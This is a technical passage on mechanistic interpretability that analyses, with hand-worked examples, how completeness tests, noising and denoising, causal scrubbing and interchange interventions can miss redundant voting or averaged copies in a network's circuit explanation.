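Under mean ablation, one working copy is enough to decide the vote, so the explanation matches the network until all of the explanation's copies are ablated. The explanation's vote then ties on every input, while the network answers correctly because it still has $g_4$ and $g_5$.

Shared resampling gives the reverse pattern. Removing $g_1$ leaves the explanation with two working copies against three that give the other input's answer, so it outputs that answer. The network still has four working copies and outputs the answer for its own input. If $K$ contains all three named copies, the network has only $g_4$ and $g_5$ left, so both it and the explanation output the other input's answer and agree on every input.

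To expose an omitted copy, $K$ must be large enough that removing it breaks the explanation, but small enough that the network still works. The right size depends on the explanation. If the explanation includes four of the five copies and the researcher uses shared resampling, $K$ must contain exactly two copies, which leaves two in the explanation and three in the network. Under mean ablation, $K$ must contain all four. An explanation that includes all five copies always passes, because the network has no copies outside it.

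Random sampling can easily miss the right set. If a researcher tests ten random sets under mean ablation, the number Wang and colleagues used, there is a 26 percent chance that none exposes the three-copy explanation. When eleven copies vote and the explanation names six, only one set in 64 works, and the chance of missing it rises to 85 percent. A greedy search succeeds only if it continues after the first two removals, which leave the score at zero.

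If the copies are averaged, completeness may add nothing to faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues use a scale on which ablated copies take their values from an input with the opposite answer. On this scale, each working copy adds one fifth to the score, so the explanation scores $(3-|K|)/5$ and the network scores $(5-|K|)/5$. Removing $K$ lowers both scores by the same amount, so the difference is always 2/5.

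The choice of $K$ does matter when the measure is squared error. Suppose an explanation omits one of 100 averaged copies and the test uses mean ablation. The incompleteness score is 0.000025 when $K$ is empty and about 0.005, roughly 200 times as much, when $K$ contains the other 99 copies. The score rises because the omitted copy, a negligible part of the intact network, is the only copy still working once the other 99 are ablated.

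### Removing the whole circuit

Researchers can save computation by removing the whole circuit from the network and checking whether the behaviour fails, instead of searching for $K$. Chen and colleagues measure completeness this way, arguing that a small sample of sets $K$ can give unreliable results. *Query Circuits* (2025), a study of how language models answer individual prompts, describes testing both a circuit and its complement (everything outside the circuit) as standard practice.

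The removal test tries only one $K$, the circuit itself. This works for the OR example, because removing $C_1$ leaves the behaviour intact, which shows that something else can produce it. It also works for the vote under mean ablation, where accuracy stays at 100 percent without the three named copies. But under shared resampling or zero ablation, accuracy drops to 50 percent, as it would if the network had no other copies, so the three-copy explanation passes. The other nine explanations that name three copies also pass.

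Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, distinguish circuits that are necessary for a behaviour from circuits that are sufficient. They give redundancy as a case where a circuit is sufficient but not necessary, which fits the OR. In the vote under shared resampling, each group of three copies is both sufficient and necessary by the usual tests, yet the explanation leaves out two identical copies. If the behaviour fails in the necessity test, this shows only that the remaining components cannot produce it alone, and they may still have been doing the same work as the circuit.

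*All Circuits Lead to Rome* finds two name-completion circuits in a trained network that barely overlap. Removing either one leaves the model doing no better than guessing, so both pass the removal test, and the paper counts both as complete. *Query Circuits* notes that when a circuit and its complement (the rest of the network) both score badly, this shows only that neither is enough on its own.

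Researchers also use "completeness" for other requirements. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), a study of how networks represent concepts, uses it to mean that every node in the circuit is necessary, which is closer to minimality. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) calls a circuit complete within certain layers when removing the other attention heads in those layers does not hurt performance. The three-copy explanation is complete by that standard, because removing $g_4$ and $g_5$ does not hurt performance.

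*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a second step to the removal test. After deleting a circuit, the researchers reran their search on the rest of the network to look for a backup. In all four models, the new circuits performed close to zero. The researchers caution that finding a backup might require a different search objective, different data or a much larger set of connections. In the voting example, any search would fail once three of the five copies are removed under shared resampling, because the remaining two cannot form a majority even though each works perfectly.

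*All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives an example where the choice of data mattered. When the researchers barred their search from using the three connections in their smallest circuit, it found no circuit with more than 80 percent accuracy on the name-completion task. They then split the sentences into two groups by which person was named first. Within each group, the search found small circuits that worked well without any of the three connections.

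### Noising, denoising and three kinds of gate

Chen and colleagues attribute incomplete circuits mainly to OR gates combined with noising, the intervention most search methods use. Noising starts with the original input and replaces a component's activation with its value on a corrupted input. Denoising starts with the corrupted input and restores a component's original value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. As the earlier example of A OR B showed, noising one input to an OR has no effect, while denoising one is enough to restore the output.

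From this, Chen and colleagues derive two corollaries about their AND, OR and ADDER gates.

- Noising finds every edge into an AND or ADDER gate but not every edge into an OR gate. Denoising finds every edge into an OR or ADDER gate but not every edge into an AND gate.
- The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all the AND and ADDER edges and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that does best on the removal test contains all the OR and ADDER edges and one edge from each AND gate.

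To do well on the removal test, a circuit needs to include only one edge from each AND gate, because removing one input disables the gate. Such a circuit could get the best possible score and still be unable to perform the task, so the test makes sense only alongside a faithfulness check.

The first corollary depends partly on the search method. A greedy search such as ACDC discards edges permanently as it goes. When it tests an OR with two inputs by noising, it discards the first edge it tests. The second edge then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. The search order therefore determines which edge is kept. A method that scores each edge while all the others remain intact finds neither edge.

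Chen and colleagues address this by running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To build a complete circuit, they look for a small one that keeps the sum of the noising and denoising errors low. Testing every combination of components would also reveal OR gates, but there are too many combinations for this to be practical.

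The combined method was tested on GPT-2 small with three tasks: completing a name, choosing an end year later than a start year, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun. Three search methods were adapted for it: ACDC; edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients; and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. The comparisons for each search method used circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a circuit found by noising alone. The gap was largest for edge attribution patching, which scores each edge with all the others in place. Faithfulness was about the same for the combined and noising-only circuits, and lower for denoising alone.

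The combined method also made the results more consistent. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For 1,000-edge circuits on the name-completion task, pairs of noising-only circuits disagreed on about 22 more edges than pairs of combined circuits with ACDC, 5 more with edge attribution patching and 90 more with Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues published only these differences, so readers can't tell how much the combined circuits still varied.

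The gates they found suggest that OR gates are linked to duplicates. Edges into the same OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. But the three name movers, which also share a role, feed the final output through an ADDER gate, so looking for duplicates only at OR gates would miss copies whose results the network adds up.

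Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mostly theoretical. The combined circuits are no more faithful than existing ones, so it is hard to show directly that they are better. The labels depend on matching the sizes of the noising and denoising circuits. If one circuit is much larger, the comparison mislabels ADDER edges as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues assume that equal numbers of edges give the best match, and in their derivations they assume that each gate feeds directly into the output.

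Their account of greedy search implies another problem with their labelling rule. For an OR with two inputs, noising keeps one edge and denoising keeps both. The rule therefore labels one edge OR and the other ADDER, although the two are interchangeable.

### The same scheme on a majority vote

Chen and colleagues hold that any circuit is a combination of their three gates. In the five-copy network, the majority vote is a single node with five incoming edges, and it is none of those gates. The same vote could in principle be built from ten AND gates, one for each group of three copies, all feeding an OR gate. The following test of their scheme on the single node was worked by hand and is not a result from their paper.

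Suppose the answer should be yes for the original input and no for the corrupted one. Noising starts with five 1s, and replacing any one of them leaves four, so the answer is still yes. Denoising starts with five 0s, and restoring one copy gives a single 1, so the answer is still no. A method that tests edges one at a time finds no copies in either direction.

A greedy noising search that begins with $g_1$ keeps $g_3$, $g_4$ and $g_5$, as in the previous section. A greedy denoising search in the same order restores $g_1$ and then $g_2$ with no effect, and discards both. Restoring a third copy flips the answer, so this search also keeps $g_3$, $g_4$ and $g_5$. Under the labelling rule, these three count as ADDER edges, and the other two copies do not appear in the circuit.

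If the denoising search runs in the opposite order, it keeps $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, and the labels change. Then $g_3$ counts as ADDER, $g_4$ and $g_5$ as AND, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ as OR, so five identical copies receive three different labels.

Other thresholds show how far the scheme depends on having a pure OR or AND.

| Copies needed for a yes | Kept by greedy noising | Kept by greedy denoising | Found by either, same order |
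|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 (majority) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 (AND) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The table assumes the original answer is yes. With pairs that go from no to yes, noising would reveal every copy in an OR, because a single 1 is enough to change the output. Switching to these pairs doesn't help with a majority vote, which treats yes and no alike.

Adding the two errors together doesn't reveal the missing copies either. If the explanation names three of the five copies, noising leaves three original values against two corrupted ones, and denoising leaves three corrupted values against two original ones. The named copies are the majority both times, so the total error is zero. The preference for small circuits then favours three copies over five. Removing one or two edges at a time, as Chen and colleagues did to check their labels, would not change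 the result of the vote.

One repair that takes little compute is to run the greedy noising search twice, in opposite orders, and combine the results. Together the two runs cover all five copies. This works for a majority vote among any odd number of copies, since each run keeps more than half. In a trained network, the combined set would be harder to interpret. Some of the connections that change with ACDC's search order may be interchangeable copies, but the variation alone is not enough to identify them.

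### Removing some components before testing others

A more direct way to find voting copies is to weaken the network first. Under shared resampling, knocking out any two copies makes each of the remaining three essential. This is Wang and colleagues' minimality test applied to components outside the circuit as well as inside it. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the search for backups described earlier, works on the same principle, but it must first disable the right number of copies. Disabling all three named copies would already break the vote, so removing $g_4$ or $g_5$ afterwards would change nothing.

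The number of sets to test limits this approach. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) points out that a circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs, while one with 400 connections has $2^{400}$ subsets. To make circuits small enough to test fully, his method repeatedly cuts the weakest connections and trains a small add-on to the model so that the remaining connections reproduce the model's original outputs. He then tested every subset of each of 19 circuits and found that 11 had no smaller faithful subset. Removing connections in pairs also revealed dependencies that single removals had missed.

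The method changes the network, though, so it cannot show how many copies the original contained. Training the five-copy network this way could give one copy so much weight that the other four were no longer needed. Senthil Kumar describes his condensed name-completion circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

Gao and Gao studied how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. They found groups of heads whose importance hardly showed when heads were removed one at a time. In Llama-3.2-3B, none of 288 single-head removals changed the model's margin for the right label by more than 0.12 nats, a unit of log-probability. They then removed, all at once, the 24 heads that seemed to hold the margin down, and the margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. They did not run Wang and colleagues'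 conditional minimality test on individual heads.

Such a result does not show that the heads are copies, because many different small contributions would produce it too. If a network adds up identical copies, amplifying a few of them should compensate for removing the rest. In the averaging version of the five-copy network, multiplying $g_1$ by five and setting the others to zero gives exactly the original output. Gao and Gao tested for this kind of compensation in Qwen3-4B. They removed 17 of a set of 20 heads that retrieve labels from the examples, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats when the labels were rare words. Amplifying the other three fourfold reduced the loss only to 0.46 nats, and amplifying them eightfold made it worse. They concluded that the removed heads carry information that the three lack. If so, an explanation that named only those three would omit more than duplicates.

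## Causal scrubbing on averaged and voted copies

Completeness tests look for omitted copies by knocking out parts of the network. Causal scrubbing instead uses the explanation to identify every activation that could change without affecting the behaviour if the explanation were right. It then changes all of these activations at once and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit.

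### The algorithm step by step

Suppose an explanation of the five-copy network includes $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ but omits $g_4$ and $g_5$. Redwood Research's algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Draw a random reference input $x$.
2. Start at the last node and look at the nodes that feed it.
3. For each named copy, draw a new input at random from those with the same value of $g$ as $x$, and run the copy on it. Each named copy gets its own new input.
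4. Draw one more input with no restriction, and run all the omitted copies on it.
5. Combine the five results by average or vote, and compare the output with the correct answer for $x$.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the results.

In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 for the parents of each named node until it reaches the input.

If the answer for $x$ is yes, the three named copies run on three other yes inputs and all output 1. The two omitted copies share a random input, so both output 1 or both output 0. The average is therefore 1 or 0.6, and the vote is always yes.

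The swaps in step 3 do no harm here because the named copies compute $g$, but they would if $g_1$ computed something else. The swaps test only how a copy groups inputs, so an explanation that labelled $g_1$ "not $g$" would also pass, since inputs with the same value of $g$ also have the same value of "not $g$". Redwood Research acknowledges that a claim about grouping is weaker than the full explanation.

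The results for the five-copy network in the rest of this section are worked by hand from these rules. They are not published experiments.

### Why the omitted copies share an input

If each omitted node received its own sampled input, the result would depend on how the researcher had divided the network into nodes. Redwood Research gives the example of an attention layer, which can be one node or one node per head. In the five-copy vote, if the explanation names two copies and the other three receive separately sampled inputs, accuracy is 87.5 percent, as in the earlier ablation table. If the researcher treats those three as a single node, they share one input and accuracy falls to 50 percent, although the network is the same.

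Redwood Research adds in an appendix that a shared input preserves some of the correlations that activations normally have. It also considers other rules reasonable. A researcher can use one random input for all omitted nodes, one for each node that receives omitted values (the default), or one for each omitted node. Each rule tests a slightly different hypothesis. Drawing more inputs separately permits more swaps, which makes the hypothesis more specific. In the five-copy network, the first two rules are the same because every copy feeds the last node.

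Even under the default rule, an explanation's score can still depend on how the graph is drawn. Redwood Research lets researchers replace a graph with any other that gives the same output on every input, so they could redraw the vote as the ten three-copy AND gates and the OR described earlier. Suppose the explanation names $g_1$, $g_2$, $g_3$ and the gate that joins them. The other nine gates now share a random input, and if the answer for that input is yes, they all output 1 and the vote comes out yes. The explanation therefore fails on half the inputs whose answer is no, although it was perfect when the vote was one node. Naming all ten gates restores the perfect score, even with $g_4$ and $g_5$ still omitted.

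Sharing an input can also hide components that cancel. A reply in the comments on the appendix describes a model that computes $\sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$, with two components producing the behaviour and one inhibiting it. An explanation that includes only one of the positive components matches the model's output. It also passes causal scrubbing under the default rule, because the two omitted components receive the same random input and still sum to zero. With separate inputs they would no longer cancel, and the output would change.

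### Why the behaviour must include the right answer

Causal scrubbing tests whether an explanation preserves the expected value of some quantity. If that quantity is the raw output of the averaging network, its expected value is one half, because $g$ is true half the time. Scrubbing doesn't change this, since every copy, named in the explanation or not, still runs on an input for which $g$ is true half the time. Even an explanation that names no copies therefore passes. The same is true of the vote if the unnamed copies share one random input, because the vote then equals $g$ on either the reference input or the random one.

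The quantity therefore has to relate the output to the input. Redwood Research usually does this by including the correct answer in the data and measuring the model's loss. An omitted copy then adds to the loss whenever the random input it is run on has a different answer from the reference input.

Measuring the loss leaves another loophole. The five-copy network never makes a mistake, so its loss is zero on every input, and a researcher can replace the whole calculation with the constant zero under the rules for redrawing graphs. Redwood Research points out this rewrite itself, and says that causal scrubbing checks whether a given explanation is faithful and was never meant to guarantee that the explanation describes a mechanism.

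### Loss recovered

Redwood Research reports results on a scale it calls the percentage of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after scrubbing, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

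Take $n$ averaged copies, omit $m$ of them, and use squared error against $g$. The intact loss is zero, and the scrubbed loss is the error found earlier for one shared random input, $2(m/n)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$. Shuffling the answers compares $g$ on two unrelated inputs, which gives a loss of $2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$. The share of loss recovered is

$$1 - \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2.$$

An explanation that includes one of two copies recovers 75 percent. Including three of five recovers 84 percent, and including nine of ten recovers 99 percent.

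The score falls by the square of the fraction of copies omitted, so an explanation can omit many copies and still score high. A researcher who accepts any explanation that recovers 95 percent would accept one that omits up to 22 percent of the copies.

The score also can't show what is wrong with an explanation. An explanation that describes $g$ correctly but omits one of the five copies scores 96 percent. So does one that groups all five copies into one node but describes $g$ slightly wrongly, so that two swaps in every hundred change the answer.

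Low scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. Redwood Research notes that its random baseline is worse than a calibrated guess made with no information, so an explanation can beat the baseline and still do worse than guessing. For example, naming one averaged copy of five recovers 36 percent, but the scrubbed loss is 0.32, while a network that always output one half would have a loss of 0.25.

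Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote in the comments on the Redwood Research post that he had wrongly thought he knew what "loss explained" meant. He could not tell from scores such as 20 or 50 percent whether an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong, though he would have been inclined to accept one that scored around 95 percent as basically correct. The averaging network shows that this threshold would be too lenient if the aim is to list every copy, though it might be reasonable if the aim is to find out what the copies compute. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

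### How the combining rule changes the score

For a vote, the score jumps from 0 to 100 percent at the third named copy, where accuracy also jumped in the earlier ablation table.

| Copies named | Average | Majority vote | OR or AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With an OR, omitting a single copy produces a wrong yes on half the no inputs. Omitting four copies has the same effect, because all the omitted copies share an input. With an AND, the error is a wrong no on half the yes inputs. Causal scrubbing therefore detects any omission from an OR or an AND, and it would detect the missing half of Wang and colleagues' imagined pair of circuits. Of the rules in the table, only the vote lets an explanation omit copies without being detected.

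Causal scrubbing is stricter here than mean ablation, which gives a perfect score to a circuit that names only one of the voting copies. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a similar gap in trained models. Its circuits were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and even one of the method's two components was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so the paper used mean ablation. It argues that unnatural activations should harm performance far more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Voting copies are an exception, because mean ablation stops the other copies from outvoting the named one. But the paper also checks that performance collapses when it ablates the parts each circuit includes. That check would expose the problem, because the vote stays correct without the named copy.

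Causal scrubbing can miss backups. Redwood Research imagines a model with three modules, trained with dropout, that normally uses only $M_1$ and $M_2$. If dropout switches off $M_2$, the model uses $M_3$ instead. Setting $M_2$ to zero therefore makes it look useless, because $M_3$ takes over. Resampling $M_2$, which gives it its value from another input, does not trigger the backup, so performance drops and shows that $M_2$ matters. That is an argument for resampling, but it also lets an explanation that omits $M_3$ pass, because $M_3$ never becomes active during the test.

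### Sampling copies separately or together

When several components compute the same feature, Redwood Research allows two ways of writing the explanation. The researcher can give each component its own node in the explanation, and the algorithm then draws a different input for each. Or the researcher can merge the components into a single node of the network, so that they all run on the same new input.

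Redwood Research has used both. It studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and proposed that two of its attention heads perform the same combined check: whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones. The explanation kept these heads separate and included a third head that checks the nesting. It recovered 93 percent of the loss. Adding more detailed claims about how the heads get their information lowered this to 72 percent.

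*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, took the other approach and treated the two induction heads in a two-layer model as one unit. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what came after the current word the last time it appeared. Running both heads on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the scores measured how much of that difference an explanation restored. The standard account of induction restored 35 percent, and a refined but still fairly specific account restored 86 percent. Because the two heads always changed together, we can't tell from these scores whether one of them would have been enough.

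The choice makes no difference for exact copies, because any input with the right value of $g$ produces the same result. It matters when the copies make errors, especially when they make the same errors.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Suppose each copy outputs $g(x)$ plus an error with variance $s^2$. The errors average to zero among yes inputs and among no inputs, and any two copies' errors on the same input have correlation $r$. The error in the average of $n$ copies then has variance

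$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Averaging shrinks the independent part of the errors but leaves the shared part unchanged. With $s^2 = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, the variance of the averaged error is $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$, which is also the network's squared loss.

If the explanation has five separate nodes, each copy runs on a different input and the errors become independent. The variance falls to $1/5 = 0.2$, so the scrubbed network has a third of the real network's loss. Merging the five copies into one node preserves the correlation between their errors and gives the correct loss of 0.6.

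The same calculation covers explanations that omit copies. The loss with shuffled answers is 1.1, and the omitted copies share one random input.

| Copies named | Loss, named copies sampled separately | Loss recovered | Loss, named copies merged | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 180% | 0.60 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 176% | 0.46 | 128% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 156% | 0.44 | 132% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 120% | 0.54 | 112% |
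| 1 | 0.76 | 68% | 0.76 | 68% |

An explanation can omit three of the five copies and still score above 100 percent. Omitting those copies adds some error, but running them on a different input from the named copies removes more. Merging the named copies does not solve this, because the omitted copies still run on a different input.

Redwood Research warns that scores above 100 percent can occur, and they should make a researcher suspicious. Comparing the scrubbed loss directly with the real loss doesn't fix the test, because naming two copies gives a loss of 0.50 or 0.54, which is closer to the real 0.60 than the 0.20 from naming all five and sampling them separately.

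Errors that offset one another have the opposite effect. If $r = -0.25$, the errors of the five copies cancel exactly and the network's loss is zero. Sampling the copies separately removes the cancellation and raises the loss to 0.2. An explanation that includes every copy but omits the correlation between their errors therefore recovers only 60 percent.

Redwood Research uses a noise term split into two parts to illustrate the general problem. Sampling the parts independently makes the noise seem to hurt performance less than it does, so an explanation can miss something elsewhere in the model that improves performance. Redwood Research also saw this effect in the parenthesis model.

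### Incomplete explanations that pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing may accept an explanation that is false or incomplete in important ways. Besides broken correlations, it gives the example of components that inhibit a behaviour, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the right name. If an explanation ignores these, the components it names look more effective than they are. This can hide the fact that the explanation has also left out components that help, which might include copies.

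*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 post, tested the method on small hand-built graphs whose workings were known. In the simplest experiment, a graph added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried all 24 orders as explanations. The method worked well here, because explanations that got more steps wrong had higher scrubbed loss.

The post also found that an explanation can pass causal scrubbing even if it is too coarse. One graph tested whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for positive numbers. An explanation that said it tested whether $x_0 > x_1$ passed with no loss, because the two tests always agree. A researcher can give a similarly coarse explanation of the five-copy network by drawing one box around all the copies and the vote and labelling it "computes $g$". This explanation recovers 100 percent and is true of the box as a whole, but it would be equally true if the box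 held one copy or fifty. The post recommends more specific explanations for this reason.

The other finding is that errors can cancel when the network itself makes mistakes. In one example, the network added up a list of numbers and then wrongly added 2, so its average error was 2. The last number was always 1 or −1. An explanation that left it out also had an average error of 2, because replacing that number made some answers worse and others better by the same amount.

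Omitted copies can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the averaging network always adds 0.4 to its output and the measure is absolute error, so the error is 0.4 on every input. Omitting two copies leaves the error at 0.4 half the time, raises it to 0.8 a quarter of the time and lowers it to zero a quarter of the time. The average is still 0.4, so an explanation with three copies recovers 100 percent. With squared error, it would recover 84 percent with or without the added 0.4.

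The post advises looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would reveal this omission immediately. Redwood Research used averages because an explanation that had to match every output would also have to account for noise that doesn't affect how well the model performs. For the vote, individual losses reveal nothing more, because with three named copies the output is right on every input.

### An adversary who adds detail

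As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add to the explanation, an idea it credits largely to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The combined explanation permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. If some addition changes the score considerably, the original was missing something important.

The adversary is good at catching explanations that leave out correlations between the copies' errors. When the explanation names all five copies but samples them separately, the adversary can require them to run on the same input, which raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.6.

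When exact copies are averaged, an explanation that includes three of five copies scores 84 percent, and adding the other two raises the score to 100 percent. With a hundred copies, adding the last one raises the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Whether the adversary exposes an omitted copy therefore depends on how large a change counts as considerable.

The adversary cannot expose the two spare copies in the vote. The three named copies already decide every vote, and adding to the explanation only reduces the number of swaps, so the loss stays at zero whether the adversary adds the spare copies or anything else. Finding the spare copies requires disabling some of the named ones, as Wang and colleagues' completeness test does.

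In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of causal scrubbing's developers suggested a version that uses whichever set of permitted swaps makes the explanation look worst. A further comment proposed choosing the single worst replacement value. This would fix the problem with the raw average, since always giving $m$ omitted copies a yes input raises the expected output from 0.5 to $0.5 + m/10$. The three-copy explanation of the vote would still pass, even if the omitted copies always gave the wrong answer.

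Redwood Research left part of the adversarial scheme unsolved. It had no general way to combine two explanations that redraw the network in incompatible ways, such as one that draws a vote as a single node and another that draws it as ten AND gates. Even if the adversary could switch to the ten-gate drawing, it would expose the nine missing gates but not the missing copies. Once the explanation includes all ten gates, three copies are again enough for a perfect score.

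## Interchange interventions, causal abstraction and local consistency

Causal scrubbing only swaps in values that the explanation treats as equivalent, so it never changes the result that a named copy computes. It therefore can't show what happens when the named copies' results change and the omitted copies' results don't. Other tests make such changes deliberately.

The 2023 comparison was the first to point out how differently these tests treat duplicates. It compares two of them, interchange interventions and locally consistent abstractions, with causal scrubbing. Interchange interventions make the same change in the network and the explanation, then compare their outputs. Locally consistent abstractions check the explanation one computational step at a time. The comparison presents both as weaker forms of causal abstraction, which checks every step after every change.

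The comparison's example of duplication is a network that averages the results of two copies of a circuit. According to the comparison, an explanation that names only one copy will often pass the local test and will fail the other tests. That is right for averages, but the results change when the copies vote, and they also depend on how the local test obtains its activations. The figures below for small networks are again worked by hand unless a source is named.

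### Making the same change in both graphs

An interchange intervention needs at least two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but sets one or more nodes to the values they take on another input, called the source. The researcher then makes the matching change in the explanation, using the same base and source, and compares the outputs.

A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. In the explanation, replacing the base input's first sum (4) with the source input's (9) changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same swap in the hidden node that supposedly holds the first sum. If the network also outputs 14, this supports the hypothesis. Agreement on all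 inputs would establish that the node plays the role the explanation gives it.

The same inputs supply the new values on both sides, so the researcher doesn't have to say how the node encodes the sum. The researcher can also change several nodes at once, each with its own source. In the version that the comparison describes, the researcher may also swap nodes that the explanation omits, which leaves the explanation unchanged.

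The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the two outputs are equal:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr\big[L_{Z \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{Z \leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the network and $H$ is the explanation. The left side is the network's output on base input $b$ when the nodes in the set $Z$ take the values they have on source input $s$, and the right side is the explanation's output after the matching change.

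### One of two averaged copies

Suppose a network averages two copies of a computation, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the explanation includes only $g_1$ and outputs its value. Let the answer be yes for the base input and no for the source input.

| Copy swapped | Explanation's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ (named) | 0 | 0.5 |
| $g_2$ (omitted) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Swapping either copy alone shows that the explanation is missing a copy. When the base and source have different answers, swapping the named copy changes the explanation's output by 1 but the network's by only one half, and swapping the omitted copy changes only the network's output. When the answers are the same, neither output changes. The accuracy for single swaps is therefore 50 percent.

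The accuracy would be the same if the explanation omitted one copy of a hundred. Swapping a named copy would move the explanation's output by 1/99 and the network's by 1/100. The two outputs would differ by about 0.0001, and any difference counts as a failure. Exact matching therefore detects any omission from an average but does not measure how much the omission matters.

According to the comparison, researchers can instead measure the distance between the outputs. When the explanation omits one of the hundred copies, swapping that copy to a different answer gives a squared error of 0.0001, compared with 0.25 when it omits one of two. The measure again shows the size of the effect, but researchers must then decide how small an error is acceptable, as in causal scrubbing.

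### Three of five voting copies

The next example uses the five-copy vote and the explanation that the network outputs the majority of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. The base answer is again yes and the source answer is no. All the swapped copies take their values from the same source input.

| Copies swapped | Explanation's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Yes | Yes |
| Two named | **No** | **Yes** |
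| One named, one omitted | Yes | Yes |
| Both omitted | Yes | Yes |
| Three named | No | No |
| Two named, one omitted | No | No |
| One named, both omitted | **Yes** | **No** |
| Any four or five | No | No |

If a researcher swaps only one copy at a time, the explanation scores 100 percent and the researcher never finds the omission, because one changed vote cannot alter either majority.

Swapping two named copies does expose the omission. The explanation then has two votes for no and one for yes, so its output flips. The network's output doesn't flip, because it still has three votes for yes, including two from the copies that the explanation left out. If we instead swap one named copy and both omitted copies, the network's output flips and the explanation's doesn't.

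Changing the explanation's rule would not help. Suppose one named copy outputs yes and the other two output no. The network then outputs yes if two omitted copies output yes, and no if none of them do. A rule that uses only the three named copies must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Swapping two copies is enough to reveal the difference between the explanation and the network when five copies vote, but larger votes require more swaps. If nine copies vote and the explanation includes five of them, the explanation's output flips after three of those five are swapped, while the network's output flips only after five swaps, so swapping two copies can't reveal the difference. With 101 copies, of which the explanation includes 51, at least 26 must be swapped.

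Choosing sets at random works much better than working up from small ones. In the five-copy vote, six of the 32 possible sets of copies (including the empty set) expose the omission, and in the nine-copy vote 110 of 512 do. A swap reveals the omission only if the source also has a different answer from the base, which happens half the time. So in the five-copy vote, about one random swap in eleven reveals the omission, and thirty random swaps would miss it only about 5 percent of the time.

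### A vote whose copies seem to do different jobs

The comparison uses its own majority-vote example to argue that tests must allow several swaps at once. In its network, five copies each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the network outputs their majority. In the explanation, two nodes check whether the number is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, and one checks both. The explanation's output is yes when at least four of the five nodes output yes.

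This explanation is wrong about four nodes and about the combining rule, but single swaps never reveal the errors. If the base number is between 5 and 10, all five nodes in the explanation output yes, and at least four still do after one swap. If the number is outside that range, only two nodes output yes, and at most three do after one swap. The explanation's output therefore always matches the network's, which doesn't change when a single vote changes.

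Two swaps are enough to make the explanation and the network give different outputs. If the base number is 7 and both of the "at least 5" nodes take their values from the number 1, the explanation has three yes votes, one short of the four it needs, and outputs no. The network also has three yes votes, but it needs only a majority, so it outputs yes. Early work on interchange interventions changed only one node of the explanation at a time, while later versions allow several.

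The comparison's explanation and the three-of-five explanation both pass tests that use single swaps, but for different reasons. The comparison's explanation includes every copy but misdescribes four of them, while the three-of-five explanation correctly describes the three copies it includes and omits the other two.

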